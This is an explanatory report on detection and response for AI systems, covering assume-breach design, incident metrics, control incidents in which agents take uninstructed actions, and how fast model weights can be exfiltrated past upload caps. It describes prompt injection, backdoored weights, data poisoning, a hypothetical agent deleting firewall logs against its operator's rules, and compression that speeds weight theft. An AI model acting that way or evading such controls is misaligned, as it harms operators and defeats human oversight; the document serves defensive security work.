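# Detection and Response as Priorities in Security for AI Systems

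## What does it mean to assume a breach, and what is there to breach in an AI system?

Computer security combines prevention, which keeps attackers out of a system, with detection and response, which involve noticing an intrusion, stopping its spread, removing it and repairing the damage. Almost every organisation does some of both and must divide its money and attention between them. That decision is harder for AI systems because they hold assets that older software does not have, and because some of them are AI agents, models connected to tools and credentials that let them take actions as well as produce text. An agent can cause damage even when there is no attacker. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has recently emphasised response. In early December, Eddy (2026) reported the agency's latest guidance in *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions*.

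### The premise and where it came from

To assume breach is to design and run a system on the premise that an attacker is already inside part of it. The premise is a design condition and need not be true of every network today, much as a naval architect asks whether a ship would stay afloat with one compartment flooded. It directs attention to what an intruder could reach from the compromised part of the system and how long it would take anyone to notice.

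Perimeter defence, by contrast, puts a strong barrier around an organisation's network and largely trusts whoever is inside. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), compares this to an airport, where passengers go through one checkpoint and are then all trusted as they mill about in the boarding area. An intruder who gets past the barrier meets no further obstacle to lateral movement, which means spreading from one compromised machine or account to others in the same environment.

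Rose and colleagues trace doubts about the perimeter to a US defence programme called "black core" and to the Jericho Forum, which in 2004 publicised the case against trusting people because of where they are on a network. John Kindervag, then at the research firm Forrester, later coined the term "zero trust". In December 2010 Debora Plunkett, head of the National Security Agency's (NSA) defensive arm, told a public forum, "We have to build our systems on the assumption that adversaries will get in." Fox News reported the remark as a rare public statement of the agency's view, while eWeek noted that the advice was not new.

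The forum took place weeks after WikiLeaks began to publish about 250,000 US diplomatic cables, a leak that shows why it is useful to assume a breach. According to eWeek's *Taking Heed to NSA's Assumption on Security Breaches Is Sound First Step*, the messaging system was open to anyone with physical access to the secure network. The leak came from someone who was already allowed inside the perimeter, so no outsider had to break through it.

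Zero trust applies the assumption of breach to access rules, so being on the company network does not by itself give anyone access. The system checks who is asking, and from what device, before it opens a session with a particular resource, and permission for one resource does not carry over to another. Least privilege gives each person or program only the minimum access its task requires. Together, zero trust and least privilege shrink the blast radius, which is everything a compromised component could reach or damage with the access it holds. NSA's *Zero Trust Implementation Guideline Primer* (2026) tells defenders who assume breach to deny requests by default and to continuously log and inspect configuration changes, access to resources and network traffic. NSA's *Best Practices Guide for Cyber Hygiene* (September 2026) lists assume breach and least privilege among its key principles for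 networks that face attackers equipped with AI.

Prevention still matters when a breach is assumed. Rose and colleagues want zero trust to prevent data breaches as well as limit lateral movement, and they expect most organisations to keep a perimeter alongside it. But access rules can fail against a thief with a valid key, because the thief can look like the key's owner, and then only detection is left.

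### One stolen key, from preparation to lessons learned

NIST's current guidance on handling such cases is Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues (2025), in *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management*, also known as SP 800-61r3. The 2012 edition treated incident response as an occasional job for a separate team, which usually finished within a day or two. Nelson and colleagues write that recovery now often takes weeks or months, and that the one certain thing about the next incident is that it will come. They arrange the work under the six Functions of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework 2.0, a general scheme for managing security risk:

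| Stage | Place in the Cybersecurity Framework 2.0 |
|---|---|
| Prepare | Govern, Identify, Protect |
| Detect | Detect |
| Contain, eradicate | Respond |
| Recover | Recover |
| Learn | Improvement, a category within Identify that takes in lessons from all the other work |

Suppose a retailer runs an AI agent that answers customers' questions and has an access key to the order database. A developer accidentally pastes the key into a public code repository, where a stranger finds it.

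Preparation should begin months before an incident. Saul (2026), who manages the customer incident response team at Amazon Web Services, advises organisations to catalogue the keys, service accounts and delegation tokens that belong to software, and to work out what they can isolate without breaking production. A retailer that has done this knows that the key exists, which agent uses it and who is authorised to switch it off. If the retailer had also applied least privilege, the key could only read orders. In this example it did not, so the key can also change orders and create further keys.

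The stranger logs in on a Friday night and begins to page through the whole database. Each request looks legitimate on its own, but the overall pattern is suspicious because the address is unfamiliar, the hour is odd, and no support agent needs that many records. Nelson and colleagues recommend that organisations monitor log-ins for unauthorised use of credentials and use software to filter events down to what a person can read. This monitoring relies on telemetry, the logs and signals that a system records about its own activity. An analyst checks the pattern against the retailer's written criteria and declares an incident. This ends the dwell time, which runs from the start of a compromise to its detection, and begins the containment time, which runs until the intruder can do no further harm.

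The team contains the incident by revoking the key and closing every session that used it. This also stops the support agent, which relied on the same key, so somebody with authority has to accept the outage. Some organisations prefer to divert the intruder into an isolated environment and gather evidence. Nelson and colleagues warn that this delays containment, and that the intruder may use the time to compromise other systems.

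Revoking one key leaves in place whatever the stranger created with it. Eradication means finding and deleting the second key they created that night, and removing the leaked copy from the repository and its history. The team can easily underestimate how much it needs to check. If it looks only at the order database, an intruder who has also reached the billing system will remain there.

During recovery, the team restores the altered orders from a known-good state, which is a stored version that someone has checked for tampering. The check is necessary because a backup made during the dwell time may contain the intruder's changes. The team also gives the agent a new key and monitors the restored service before declaring the incident closed. Restoring a backup can't undo the exposure of the orders that the intruder copied.

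Another question is why a long-lived key with such wide powers existed at all. The retailer might switch to credentials that expire when a job ends. Nelson and colleagues want lessons like this shared as soon as someone identifies them, rather than after a recovery that may take weeks.

### What an AI system adds

The key in this story could have belonged to any program, but an AI system has further parts that an attacker can steal or alter. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, a preliminary NIST draft (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), lists models, agents, algorithms, prompts and data. A working inventory for a deployed system is a little longer.

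| Asset | What it is | What compromise looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numerical parameters that make up a trained model | Someone copies the files and runs the model out of the owner's sight, or swaps in altered weights with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a chosen trigger sets off |
| Training data | The material from which the model learns | Planted examples bias the model or give it a backdoor, and the effect appears only after training |
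| System prompt | The operator's standing instructions to the model | An outsider extracts it and learns the system's rules, or an intruder rewrites it and changes every later conversation |
| Retrieval store | Documents that the system searches and adds to the model's input | A planted document contains instructions that the model follows, or confidential documents leak out through answers |
| Agent memory | Notes that an agent keeps between tasks | A false or hostile entry goes on steering the agent long after the message that planted it has gone |
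| Tool credentials | Keys and tokens with which an agent logs in to other services | A thief acts under the agent's name with all of its permissions |
| Serving software | The programs, packages and machines that run the model | An attacker exploits an ordinary flaw or a malicious package, then reads conversations or reaches the weights and keys |

A company can cancel a stolen key in seconds, but it has no way to disable a stolen copy of a model's weights, and whoever holds that copy can run the model. Detecting the theft after the copy has left does little to undo the loss.

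The system prompt, the retrieval store and the memory share a different weakness, which is that a language model receives its instructions and its data as one stream of text. A person who can write into a document that the model will read therefore has some control over the system. This kind of attack, called prompt injection, can succeed without changing any code, in which case a monitor that looks for altered programs will not detect it.

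Credentials make the other compromises worse. The Australian government's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) and five partner agencies describe a hypothetical procurement agent with broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, inherits the agent's access, and uses it to modify contracts and approve payments. The audit logs show these actions as a trusted agent's normal work, which delays detection. The stolen key at the retailer was used from a strange address, but here the misuse comes from the agent itself, at its usual hours and through its usual connections.

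Diagnosis is harder too. Megas and colleagues judge that vulnerabilities in AI systems tend to be more opaque, harder to predict, and harder to verify once they appear than those in other computer systems. Some are inherent in the model or its training data, so a responder who has found the fault may have no patch to apply.

### The AI system as target and as source

In every item in that inventory, the AI system is the target. Officials defined AI incidents that way until recently. When CISA ran an exercise on AI security incidents in June 2024, SecurityWeek reported a definition covering events that jeopardise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the AI system, of systems it enables or creates, or of the information on them.

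In October 2026 three US agencies added a second category, the control incident. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) covers the training and evaluation of "super intelligence (SI)", the term that US government documents of late 2026 use for AI. It keeps the existing legal definition of a cybersecurity incident as an occurrence that, without lawful authority, actually or imminently jeopardises the integrity, confidentiality or availability of information or an information system, or that violates or threatens to violate law or security policy. It defines a control incident as one in which one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the limits an operator has set on the task, or the measures that ensure human oversight. The AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas the target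 of a cybersecurity incident is a system or its information.

NIST, NSA and CISA call an action "uninstructed" only when neither the operator nor an adversary directed it. An agent that leaks files because of a prompt injection or a deliberately planted backdoor has followed hostile instructions, so the agencies do not treat such actions as the primary cause of a control incident.

In a case from the Australian-led guidance, an agent that installs software patches has write access across the file system. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent deletes them. This is a cybersecurity incident because an adversary gave the instruction. If the same agent deleted the same logs unprompted, to free disk space for a patch and against its operator's rules, that would be a control incident, provided the deletion counted as significant. The missing files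 look identical in both cases, so the responder can tell the cases apart only by reconstructing what the agent had read and why it acted.

The two categories can also overlap. An agent that breaks into another company's server on its own initiative causes a control incident, and also a cybersecurity incident at the other company. Other control incidents involve no intrusion, such as the unauthorised financial transactions and unauthorised manipulation of physical machinery that NIST, NSA and CISA mention. The agencies also define a near-miss as an occurrence that stopped short of a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

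The difference between an attack and a control incident may hardly matter in the first hour of a response, since the team has to stop the agent either way, but it matters at eradication. After an attack, the team has to evict an intruder and close the way in. After a control incident, the fault may lie in the model, its instructions or its permissions, and restarting from a clean copy of the same model may bring the same behaviour back. NIST, NSA and CISA therefore extend the assumption of breach to the agent. Their ten voluntary practices include building controls on the expectation that agents will frequently find and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities.

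### "Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services"

Agencies in five countries had already reached a similar position for organisations that merely use agents. CISA (2026) announced the joint guidance *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* on 1 May, together with NSA and the national cyber security centres of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The agencies conclude that, until security practices, evaluation methods and standards mature, organisations should assume agents may behave unexpectedly and should put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains".

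For resilience, ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend agents that stop and refer uncertain cases to a person, and systems that keep working in part when one component fails. For reversibility, they recommend storing versions of an agent that the operator can roll back to, and requiring human approval before actions that are hard to undo, such as deleting critical records. To contain failures, they advise organisations to separate high-risk agents from the rest, restrict an agent's permissions automatically when it behaves oddly, and deny agents write access to their own activity logs.

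These restrictions make agents less useful, because an agent that waits for approval saves less labour and one with narrow permissions can do fewer jobs. The agencies openly accept this trade-off and even advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Yet they also observe that agents increasingly support mission-critical work in critical infrastructure and defence. The advice to limit agents to low-risk tasks comes late for those operators, but they can still use the advice on containment.

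How well the measures work is much less certain. The agencies illustrate the risks with hypothetical scenarios and concede that gaps in current evaluation methods make reliable validation of agent security "nearly impossible". Their case rests on engineering judgement and long experience with ordinary networks. That is a reasonable basis for limiting an agent's access, since an agent cannot misuse a permission it lacks, whatever goes wrong. It is a weaker basis for trusting monitors to notice a misbehaving agent in time, particularly as the agencies warn that agents can work faster than people can watch them.

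## How are detection and response measured?

Most measures of detection and response are lengths of time between two events, such as an intruder getting in and somebody noticing. They are hard to compare because organisations measure between different events, and because the longest intrusions may never be counted. The data also come from ordinary networks, where the intruder was usually a person typing commands rather than an AI agent.

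### The measures on one timeline

Suppose the theft of the retailer's key went as follows.

| Clock time | Event | What it marks |
|---|---|---|
| Friday 21:40 | A developer pastes the key into a public repository | Exposure, but no compromise yet |
| Friday 22:10 | A stranger logs in to the order database with the key | Dwell time and breakout time begin |
| Friday 22:52 | The stranger creates a second key and enters the billing system with it | Breakout time ends at 42 minutes |
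| Saturday 09:30 | Monitoring software raises an alert | – |
| Saturday 09:50 | An analyst opens the alert | – |
| Saturday 10:10 | The analyst declares an incident | Dwell time ends at 12 hours; containment time begins |
| Saturday 11:40 | The team has revoked both keys and closed every session | Containment time ends at 90 minutes; recovery time begins |
| Sunday 17:40 | The restored orders and the support agent are back in service | Recovery time ends at 30 hours |

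Dwell time does not include the half-hour when the key was public but unused. Recovery time runs from containment to the return of normal service, though a team that measured it from detection would report 31.5 hours for the same incident.

Breakout time is the time an intruder takes to move from the first compromised machine to others. Defenders can confine the intruder to that first machine only if dwell time (the time until detection) plus containment time is shorter than breakout time. The retailer took 13.5 hours to detect and contain its intruder, but the breakout time was 42 minutes.

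An organisation with several incidents can average any of these times. Rapid7 (2015), a security company, gives the usual formula for the average time to detect:

mean time to detect = sum of (time of detection − time of occurrence) ÷ number of incidents

If the retailer had three incidents in a year, with dwell times of 3, 12 and 405 hours, its mean time to detect would be 140 hours. The median, the middle value in the sorted list, would be 12 hours. One long intrusion can greatly increase the mean, but the median would still be 12 hours even if the worst intrusion had lasted a year. Means and medians can be calculated the same way for containment and recovery times. *The CIS Security Metrics v1.1.0*, published by the Center for Internet Security in 2010, already included mean time to incident discovery and mean time to incident recovery.

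The share of breaches found internally is the fraction of known incidents in which the organisation itself found the first evidence. The retailer's case counts as internal because its own software raised the alert. If a bank had reported odd charges before that, the case would count as external.

A metric's name alone does not show what was measured. Contrast Security's *Metrics That Actually Matter* defines mean time to detect as the time from the creation of an alert to the moment an analyst opens it. On the retailer's weekend that time is 20 minutes, well inside the one hour that Contrast Security sets for its middle level of performance. The figure is useful for managing a team of analysts, but it leaves out the more than eleven hours that the stranger spent in the database before the software created an alert.

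### Mandiant's figures for 2025

The best-known dwell-time figures come from M-Trends, the annual report of Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. The *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) draws on more than 500,000 hours of investigations in 2025, and its metrics cover the targeted attacks that Mandiant's consultants investigated that year. The median dwell time was 14 days, up from 11 in 2024. It was 122 days both for espionage and for cases of North Korean IT workers taking remote jobs under false identities.

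In *M-Trends 2026*, Kutscher (2026), who heads Mandiant's consulting business, writes that the rise likely reflects attackers' growing sophistication, particularly in evading defences. Mandiant also offers a different explanation: the number of espionage and North Korean cases. Espionage groups made up 16% of the threat clusters, or sets of related attacker activity, that the firm observed in 2025, up from 8% the year before. The financially motivated share fell from 55% to 41%. A change like that in the mix of attackers can raise the median even if defenders catch every kind of intruder as fast as before, so the three extra days are weak evidence that detection got worse.

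Victims found the first evidence themselves in 52% of cases, up from 43% in 2024. Outsiders alerted them in 34% of cases, and the attackers did in the remaining 14%. According to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*, the median dwell time was about nine days when the victim found the intruder and 25 days when an outsider did. The article gives the 2024 median for outsiders' warnings as 11 days, but *M-Trends 2025* (Kutscher, 2025) gives it as 26 days, with 10 days for internal discovery. By Mandiant's figures, both medians fell by about a day while the overall median rose by three days. This is possible because each median depends only on the middle of its own list. Mandiant reports slightly fewer discoveries within a week and more between one week and six months.

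Some criminals divide an attack between two groups. The first gains access, often with a fake browser update or a malicious advertisement, and passes it to the second, which steals data or deploys ransomware. SecurityWeek's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) reports that the median time from first access to this hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. It explains that the process is often automated, with the first group delivering the second group's malware directly instead of advertising the access for sale.

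The number is a weaker measure of the time available to defenders than it seems. Help Net Security notes that the pattern appeared in only 9% of the 2025 investigations, up from 4% in 2022. The time of a hand-off also doesn't show when the second group starts to use its access. In one case the article describes, the second group began hands-on activity about 70 minutes after the first infection, then went on to destroy backups and deploy ransomware. A team that had treated the first, minor-looking alert as urgent would have had about an hour to prevent this.

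### The trend since 2011

Over a longer period, dwell time has fallen greatly. Mandiant's first M-Trends report, in 2011, gave a median of 416 days, according to the firm's article for RSA Conference, *Under a Month! Organizations Are Detecting Threats Faster than Ever Before*. The decline has not been steady, and Computer Weekly's *Average attacker dwell time nearly six months for EMEA, study shows* recorded a small rise as early as 2017. The reporting periods also vary in length, and Kutscher (2022) gave a median for a fifteen-month period. Google Cloud published the figures for 2022 and 2023.

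| Period | Median dwell time | Found internally | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| First report (2011) | 416 days | 6% | RSA Conference |
| 2015 | 146 days | – | SecurityWeek |
| 2016 | 99 days | – | Computer Weekly |
| 2017 | 101 days | – | Computer Weekly |
| October 2019 to September 2020 | 24 days | 59% | RSA Conference |
| October 2020 to December 2021 | 21 days | – | Kutscher |
| 2022 | 16 days | 37% | Google Cloud |
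| 2023 | 10 days | 46% | Google Cloud |
| 2024 | 11 days | 43% | Mandiant |
| 2025 | 14 days | 52% | Mandiant |

In the table, the median fell by a third between 2019–20 and 2022, yet the share of breaches that victims found themselves dropped from 59% to 37%. Even after the latest improvement, that share is lower than it was in 2019–20. Something other than better detection by victims must therefore have shortened the median.

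Outsiders now give warning much sooner, which is part of the answer. In 2019–20 the median was 73 days for cases that an outsider reported and 12 days for cases that the victim found. By 2025 the medians had fallen to 25 days and about nine days. Victims' own detection has improved by roughly three days in five years, a real gain but far smaller than the drop in the headline series.

Fourteen days also gives an attacker plenty of time. Google Cloud reported that Mandiant's red teams, which test clients' networks by attacking them with permission, need five to seven days on average to reach their objectives.

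### Breakout time

CrowdStrike (2026), a security company that monitors its customers' machines, says in its Global Threat Report that the average breakout time was 29 minutes in 2025 and the fastest was 27 seconds. It calls the average a 65% increase in speed over 2024, which implies about 48 minutes for that year. In one intrusion, the attacker began copying data out within four minutes of getting in. Adam Meyers, CrowdStrike's head of intelligence, was still citing the 29-minute and 27-second figures in September 2026 (Nicole, 2026, *Agentic adversaries cut attacker intrusion times to minutes*).

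CrowdStrike's 29-minute average covers only what it calls eCrime, so it excludes the espionage that lengthens Mandiant's dwell times. Mandiant's 14 days is a median, drawn from a different set of victims, so subtracting one figure from the other wouldn't give a meaningful gap. But the figures differ by a factor of about 700, and no plausible correction would bring them close. In a typical intrusion that Mandiant investigates, a criminal working at the average speed would have moved on to other machines long before anyone noticed.

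Breakout time also has a selection problem, because it is measured only for intruders who break out. Defenders are most likely to stop the slow ones. If defenders get better at this, the average breakout time among the remaining intruders falls, even if attackers haven't become faster. It is unknown how much of the drop from 48 minutes to 29 this effect explains. The 27-second record doesn't have this problem, and it shows that a defence that relies on a person reading an alert will sometimes be too late.

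### What dwell time hides

Investigators can count only the intrusions that somebody has found. If five known intrusions had dwell times of 2, 5, 14, 30 and 200 days, the median would be 14 days and the mean about 50. Including a sixth intruder who had spent 400 days undetected in another network would raise the median to 22 days and the mean to about 109. The published figure is therefore too low, but nobody can say by how much without knowing how many such cases exist.

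The error can also make an improvement in detection look like a decline. If better monitoring exposes the 400-day intruder next year, the published median rises from 14 to 22 days. The median for Europe, the Middle East and Africa rose from 106 days to 175 in 2017. Bisson (2018) quotes Stuart McKenzie, a vice president at Mandiant, as saying of those figures that detecting such long attacks is a positive development, "but it increases the dwell time statistic". The same effect may partly explain the 2025 rise, since victims found more of the intrusions themselves that year.

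Even for a known intrusion, investigators usually have to infer the start date from whatever traces survive. Mandiant found that cases involving BRICKSTORM, a stealthy backdoor that intruders plant on network equipment, had an average dwell time of 393 days. Many organisations keep logs for only 90 days, so the record of such a break-in is gone by the time they find the intruder. Some intruders also wipe logs or falsify the dates on files. An investigator who dated a 393-day intrusion from the oldest surviving log entry would record a dwell time of 90 days, about 300 days too short.

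Monitoring software also estimates when an intrusion began. According to Metabase, which makes data-analysis tools, CrowdStrike's and SentinelOne's monitoring products date an intrusion from the earliest process or connection they can link to the alert. If the retailer's software had linked its alert only to a bulk download at 03:10, it would have recorded a dwell time of seven hours instead of twelve. A team's results can therefore change when it changes its estimation method, even if its defences stay the same.

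Mandiant's figures describe organisations that hired Mandiant, and other firms report different ones. Black Hat Middle East and Africa's *Detection at dusk* (2025) compares three reports from that year. The median was 11 days for Mandiant, seven for Unit 42, the response team at Palo Alto Networks, and two for Sophos. The Sophos figure mixes two kinds of customer. The median was seven days for those who called the firm in after an incident. For those whose networks Sophos already monitored, it was three days for ransomware and one day for everything else. Constant monitoring probably finds intruders sooner, but it also picks up small incidents that nobody would hire an investigator to handle, and the medians can't separate the two effects. All these firms also sell detection or response, which is a reason to read their definitions closely, but not to dismiss their data.

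Extortion distorts median dwell time because attackers who encrypt a company's files end the dwell time themselves by leaving a note demanding payment. Kutscher reported a median of five days in 2024 for cases in which the attacker told the victim, half the figure for internal discovery. In 2025, victims learned of the intrusion from the attacker in 44% of ransomware cases. Adding two such cases to the five above, with ransom notes on days 3 and 4, lowers the median from 14 days to 5, even though the defenders have detected nothing sooner and two more organisations have lost their files.

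A short dwell time can therefore mean that the defender was quick or that the attacker had finished. Mandiant acknowledges that ransomware influences its series. The median for internally found cases largely avoids this problem, so it is a better guide to defenders' skill than the headline number, although it still excludes intruders nobody has found.

The headline metrics that Kutscher lists for 2025 cover dwell time, how intruders got in, who found the breach and which industries were affected. They don't measure how well organisations contain an intruder or recover, so an organisation can't use them to compare its containment time with anyone else's.

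### Measures that suit AI systems

Mandiant does not consider 2025 the year when breaches were the direct result of AI, so its medians mostly describe attacks by people on ordinary networks. The pace of attacks has since changed. Meyers told an interviewer in September 2026 that CrowdStrike had tracked about 26 adversaries using AI agents in the previous 30 days, more than in the whole year before. Nicole reports that in one intrusion, an agent working for VAULT PANDA, a group that CrowdStrike links to China, ran 1,100 commands in 58 minutes.

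CrowdStrike's chief executive, George Kurtz, argues that "breakout time is over" because attacks at the speed of a model leave a human analyst no time to intervene, according to *CrowdStrike's Fal.Con 2026* (Smith, 2026). He said this at an event where his company was promoting a product to control agents, and his colleague's example doesn't fully support the claim, since 58 minutes is long enough for an alert team to act. The example does show that an attack can now do much more damage in an hour than it used to. For AI systems, it makes sense to keep measuring elapsed time and also to count what happened during that time.

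**Actions before containment** is the number of operations that an intruder or faulty agent completes between its first harmful step and the point where it can no longer act. The VAULT PANDA agent averaged about 19 commands a minute. At that rate, an agent could run some 15,000 commands in the 13.5 hours between the retailer's break-in and its containment, while a person typing one a minute could run about 800. Every time-based measure would be the same in both cases. A raw total gives the same weight to listing a folder as to deleting a database, so a response team would learn much more from a count of the actions that changed something and a separate count of those that nobody can reverse.

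The same count works for control incidents, where dwell time is awkward to apply because nobody has broken in. Measurement can start at the agent's first significant uninstructed action, but investigators have to decide which action that was, so the start date is again an inference.

When someone steals a model, the important measure is how many bytes of the weights got out before containment. Suppose the weights fill one terabyte. A thief who copies 20 megabytes a second has almost the whole model after 13.5 hours, while one limited to 1 megabyte a second has about 5%. The dwell time is the same, but only the first thief is close to having a model that runs. The byte count can understate the loss, because a thief may be able to compress the weights before sending them, and a smaller copy of somewhat lower quality may still be valuable. The fair comparison is with the size of the smallest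 useful copy, which is harder to establish than the size of a file.

**Users served by a corrupted model.** If someone has altered a model or its system prompt, the harm grows with the number of people who receive its answers. A public chatbot that gains 2,000 new users an hour would reach 27,000 people in 13.5 hours, while an internal tool with 40 users would reach 40 in a month. Judged by dwell time, the internal tool's incident is more than fifty times worse. The user count is an upper limit on the number of people harmed, since many may never trigger a backdoor, but the operator can calculate this count from ordinary usage logs on the first day, before anyone understands what the alteration does.

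**Versions affected.** Developers build models and software on top of one another's work, so one corrupted component can end up in many products. In an August post on its Threat Hunting Report, CrowdStrike (2026) describes a North Korean group that inserted a malicious software package into at least 131 packages of Mastra, a framework for building AI applications. Responders can judge how much they have to replace from the number of affected packages, but not from the length of the intrusion. That number keeps growing after the developer has shut the intruder out, for as long as other people keep building with the corrupted component.

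These counts can also show that an attack did a lot of damage despite a fast response. In LLMjacking, thieves run AI models on somebody else's account. The same post describes a case that generated nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes. A team that had detected and stopped it at that point would have had one of the best response times in the industry, but would still have faced a very large bill.

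Companies publish such figures for single incidents. Besides the CrowdStrike examples, Smith reports more than 17,000 agent actions in the July 2026 incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. But Mandiant's headline metrics for 2025 and CrowdStrike's two announcements from 2026 contain no annual median for any of these four measures. Companies also tend to publicise their most dramatic cases, so a few large counts are weak evidence of what is typical. An operator whose agent took 500 unwanted actions before anyone stopped it can't tell from these reports whether it responded slowly or unusually quickly.

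## When is detection worth more than prevention?

Whether to spend on detection or prevention depends on how damage builds up after a break-in, because finding an intruder an hour sooner prevents only the damage the intruder would have done in that hour. If a thief is paging through a retailer's orders, the harm grows every hour, so quick detection avoids most of the loss. Copying a model's weights does little harm until the copy is complete, when nearly all the harm occurs at once, so an alarm after that point is too late to prevent most of it.

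### Schwartau's rule

Winn Schwartau, an author on information warfare, called his way of putting this choice into numbers time-based security. Schwartau (1998), in *Time-based security explained*, offered formulas for practitioners and vendors. The central one is:

P > D + R

Protection time (P) is how long a defence holds out once an attack begins. Detection time (D) and reaction time (R) correspond closely to dwell time and containment time. When P is greater than D + R, the defenders stop the attack before it succeeds.

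Schwartau illustrates the rule with a jewellery store robbery. The police need 20 seconds to analyse the alarm call, 20 seconds to call a car, and one to four minutes to reach the store. The robbers count on this taking two minutes in total. Adding one second for the alarm itself, they have 121 seconds if the window offers no protection. A window that takes longer than that to break would prevent the robbery. But given the range of police travel times, the total can be anywhere from 101 to 281 seconds. A window that lasts 150 seconds would hold until the police arrive on some nights but not others, so defenders should compare P with their slow response times as well as their average.

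In an article for Times Higher Education, Schwartau argued that "fortress mentality" had failed for 5,000 years of military history, and that faster detection and reaction would let companies rely less on "the unmeasurable protection process". But nobody can check that P exceeds D + R without a value for P, and for most software that value is unknown, because attackers might need a year to find a flaw or one of them may already know it. Schwartau instead measures exposure time, the time an intruder has to do damage unhindered. The retailer's key sat in a public repository, so P was zero and the exposure time was D + R, or 13.5 hours.

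Farhang and Grossklags (2017), in *When to Invest in Security*, looked for real data on how long attackers take to steal data and how long breaches take to discover, using a public database of 5,856 disclosed breaches. Of the 1,795 that involved hacking or malware, 150 had an exact discovery time, with a mean of 198 days, and only five had an exact time for the data theft. Four of those five also had a numerical discovery time, and in all four the data was stolen before anyone noticed. In one case, the theft took two days and discovery took 15. This is weak evidence about defences in general, because a database of breaches contains few of the attacks that defenders stopped in time.

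Farhang and Grossklags also model a defender who resets the system to a safe state at regular intervals. If the retailer replaced its keys every six hours, the stolen key would stop working within six hours even if nobody noticed the theft. The thief's second key would keep working unless the reset covered every key on the account.

### A simple model of loss

Schwartau's rule gives a yes or no answer, but most breaches do some damage and the question is how much. A simple model is:

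expected loss = p × H(D + R)

Here p is the probability of a breach in a given year, and H is the damage accumulated by the time the defenders contain it. Suppose the retailer has a 20% chance of a breach each year, and that an intruder costs it $10,000 an hour for 13.5 hours. The expected loss is 0.2 × $135,000, or $27,000 a year. Because damage grows at a constant rate, halving the time to containment reduces the expected loss to $13,500, the same as halving the probability of a breach.

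Other damage curves break the tie. In this table, T stands for D + R.

| How damage grows | Example | Loss after halving p | Loss after halving T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steadily, with T | A thief runs models on a stolen account at a constant rate | 50% | 50% |
| Faster and faster, with T² | A corrupted package spreads into more and more products | 50% | 25% |
| Slower and slower, with √T | An intruder takes the most valuable records first | 50% | 71% |
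| All at the start | An attacker wipes irreplaceable files in the first minute | 50% | 100% |
| All at one later moment | A thief finishes copying a model's weights | 50% | 0% if containment now comes before that moment, otherwise 100% |

If damage H(T) is a smooth function of response time T, cutting T by one per cent reduces the loss by about T × H′(T) ÷ H(T) per cent, where H′(T) is the damage that one more unit of time adds. When this figure is above 1, a small percentage cut in response time is worth more than the same percentage cut in the probability of a breach, and when it is below 1, prevention is worth more.

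When damage accelerates over time, the longest intrusions also matter more than their effect on the mean duration would indicate. If half of all intrusions last one day and half last 19, the mean is ten days. With damage proportional to T², the average damage is 181 units, compared with 100 if every intrusion lasted ten days. Such an organisation would gain more by detecting its longest intrusions sooner than by shortening the brief ones by a few minutes.

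The model leaves out the price of each improvement, and detection is often cheaper to improve. Suppose an organisation has 20 independent ways in, each with a 5% chance of letting an intruder through in a year. The chance of at least one breach is 64%. Closing one way in lowers that only to 62%, and halving it would mean closing 12 or 13. Better monitoring inside the network shortens an intrusion whichever way the intruder came in.

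Halving the longer of T's two parts shortens T the most. In April 2026 an outside tip alerted Anthropic that contractors at data-labelling vendors had exploited a flaw to obtain an access key. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the access path had been open for several weeks, and for roughly two of them it led to Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of the tip. Halving the containment time would have saved at most 45 minutes, while halving the time to detection would have saved a week or more.

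### How long it takes to steal a model

A one-terabyte file (8 trillion bits) takes 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours, to leave a data centre at 1 gigabit per second, and about nine days at 10 megabits per second. The limit on outbound traffic therefore sets P, which the defender can calculate in advance.

Once a thief has copied all of a model's weights out of the developer's systems, a response recovers little. RAND, a research institute, warned in its report on securing model weights that a thief would gain a "nearly unrestrained ability to abuse them". A hidden watermark in the weights may help investigators trace a stolen copy to its owner, but it doesn't get the copy back.

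In 2024, Ryan Greenblatt proposed limits of this kind in Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*. He pointed out that weights are much larger than most secrets a defender wants to protect, such as emails or source code. A cap on uploads could therefore stop a thief with complete control of the inference servers from stealing the weights, while still letting ordinary answers reach customers.

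A cap on output is less effective for a popular service, which has to send out a lot of text. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, a 2026 post, roughly estimates that OpenAI produces one terabyte of text a day and that a frontier model is about the same size. A cap just high enough for customers would therefore let a thief copy the model in one day. A commenter objected that a thief who used the whole allowance would block every customer's request, and somebody would notice. A thief who wanted to avoid blocking customers could use only the spare capacity. If the cap were 1.2 terabytes a day and customers used 1 terabyte, the copy would take five days.

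The post accompanies *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell, Henniger and colleagues, 2026), a paper about compressing answers before they leave the server so that the operator can set a tighter cap. On text resembling real chatbot conversations, the paper's best lossless method raises the one-day estimate to about ten days.

Thieves can compress too. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, shrank a small model, Qwen2-1.5B, sixteenfold. After further training on about 0.01% as much text as the original model had needed, it lost only 1.6% on a standard knowledge test. Their experiments with a larger model suggest that reductions of 100 times or more may be possible, but they inferred this from how accurately they could reconstruct the weights, without testing the restored model's abilities. The effect on a one-terabyte file would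 be large:

| Outbound limit | Full file | Compressed 16 times | Compressed 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 8 minutes | 80 seconds |
| 10 megabits per second | 9 days | 14 hours | 2.2 hours |
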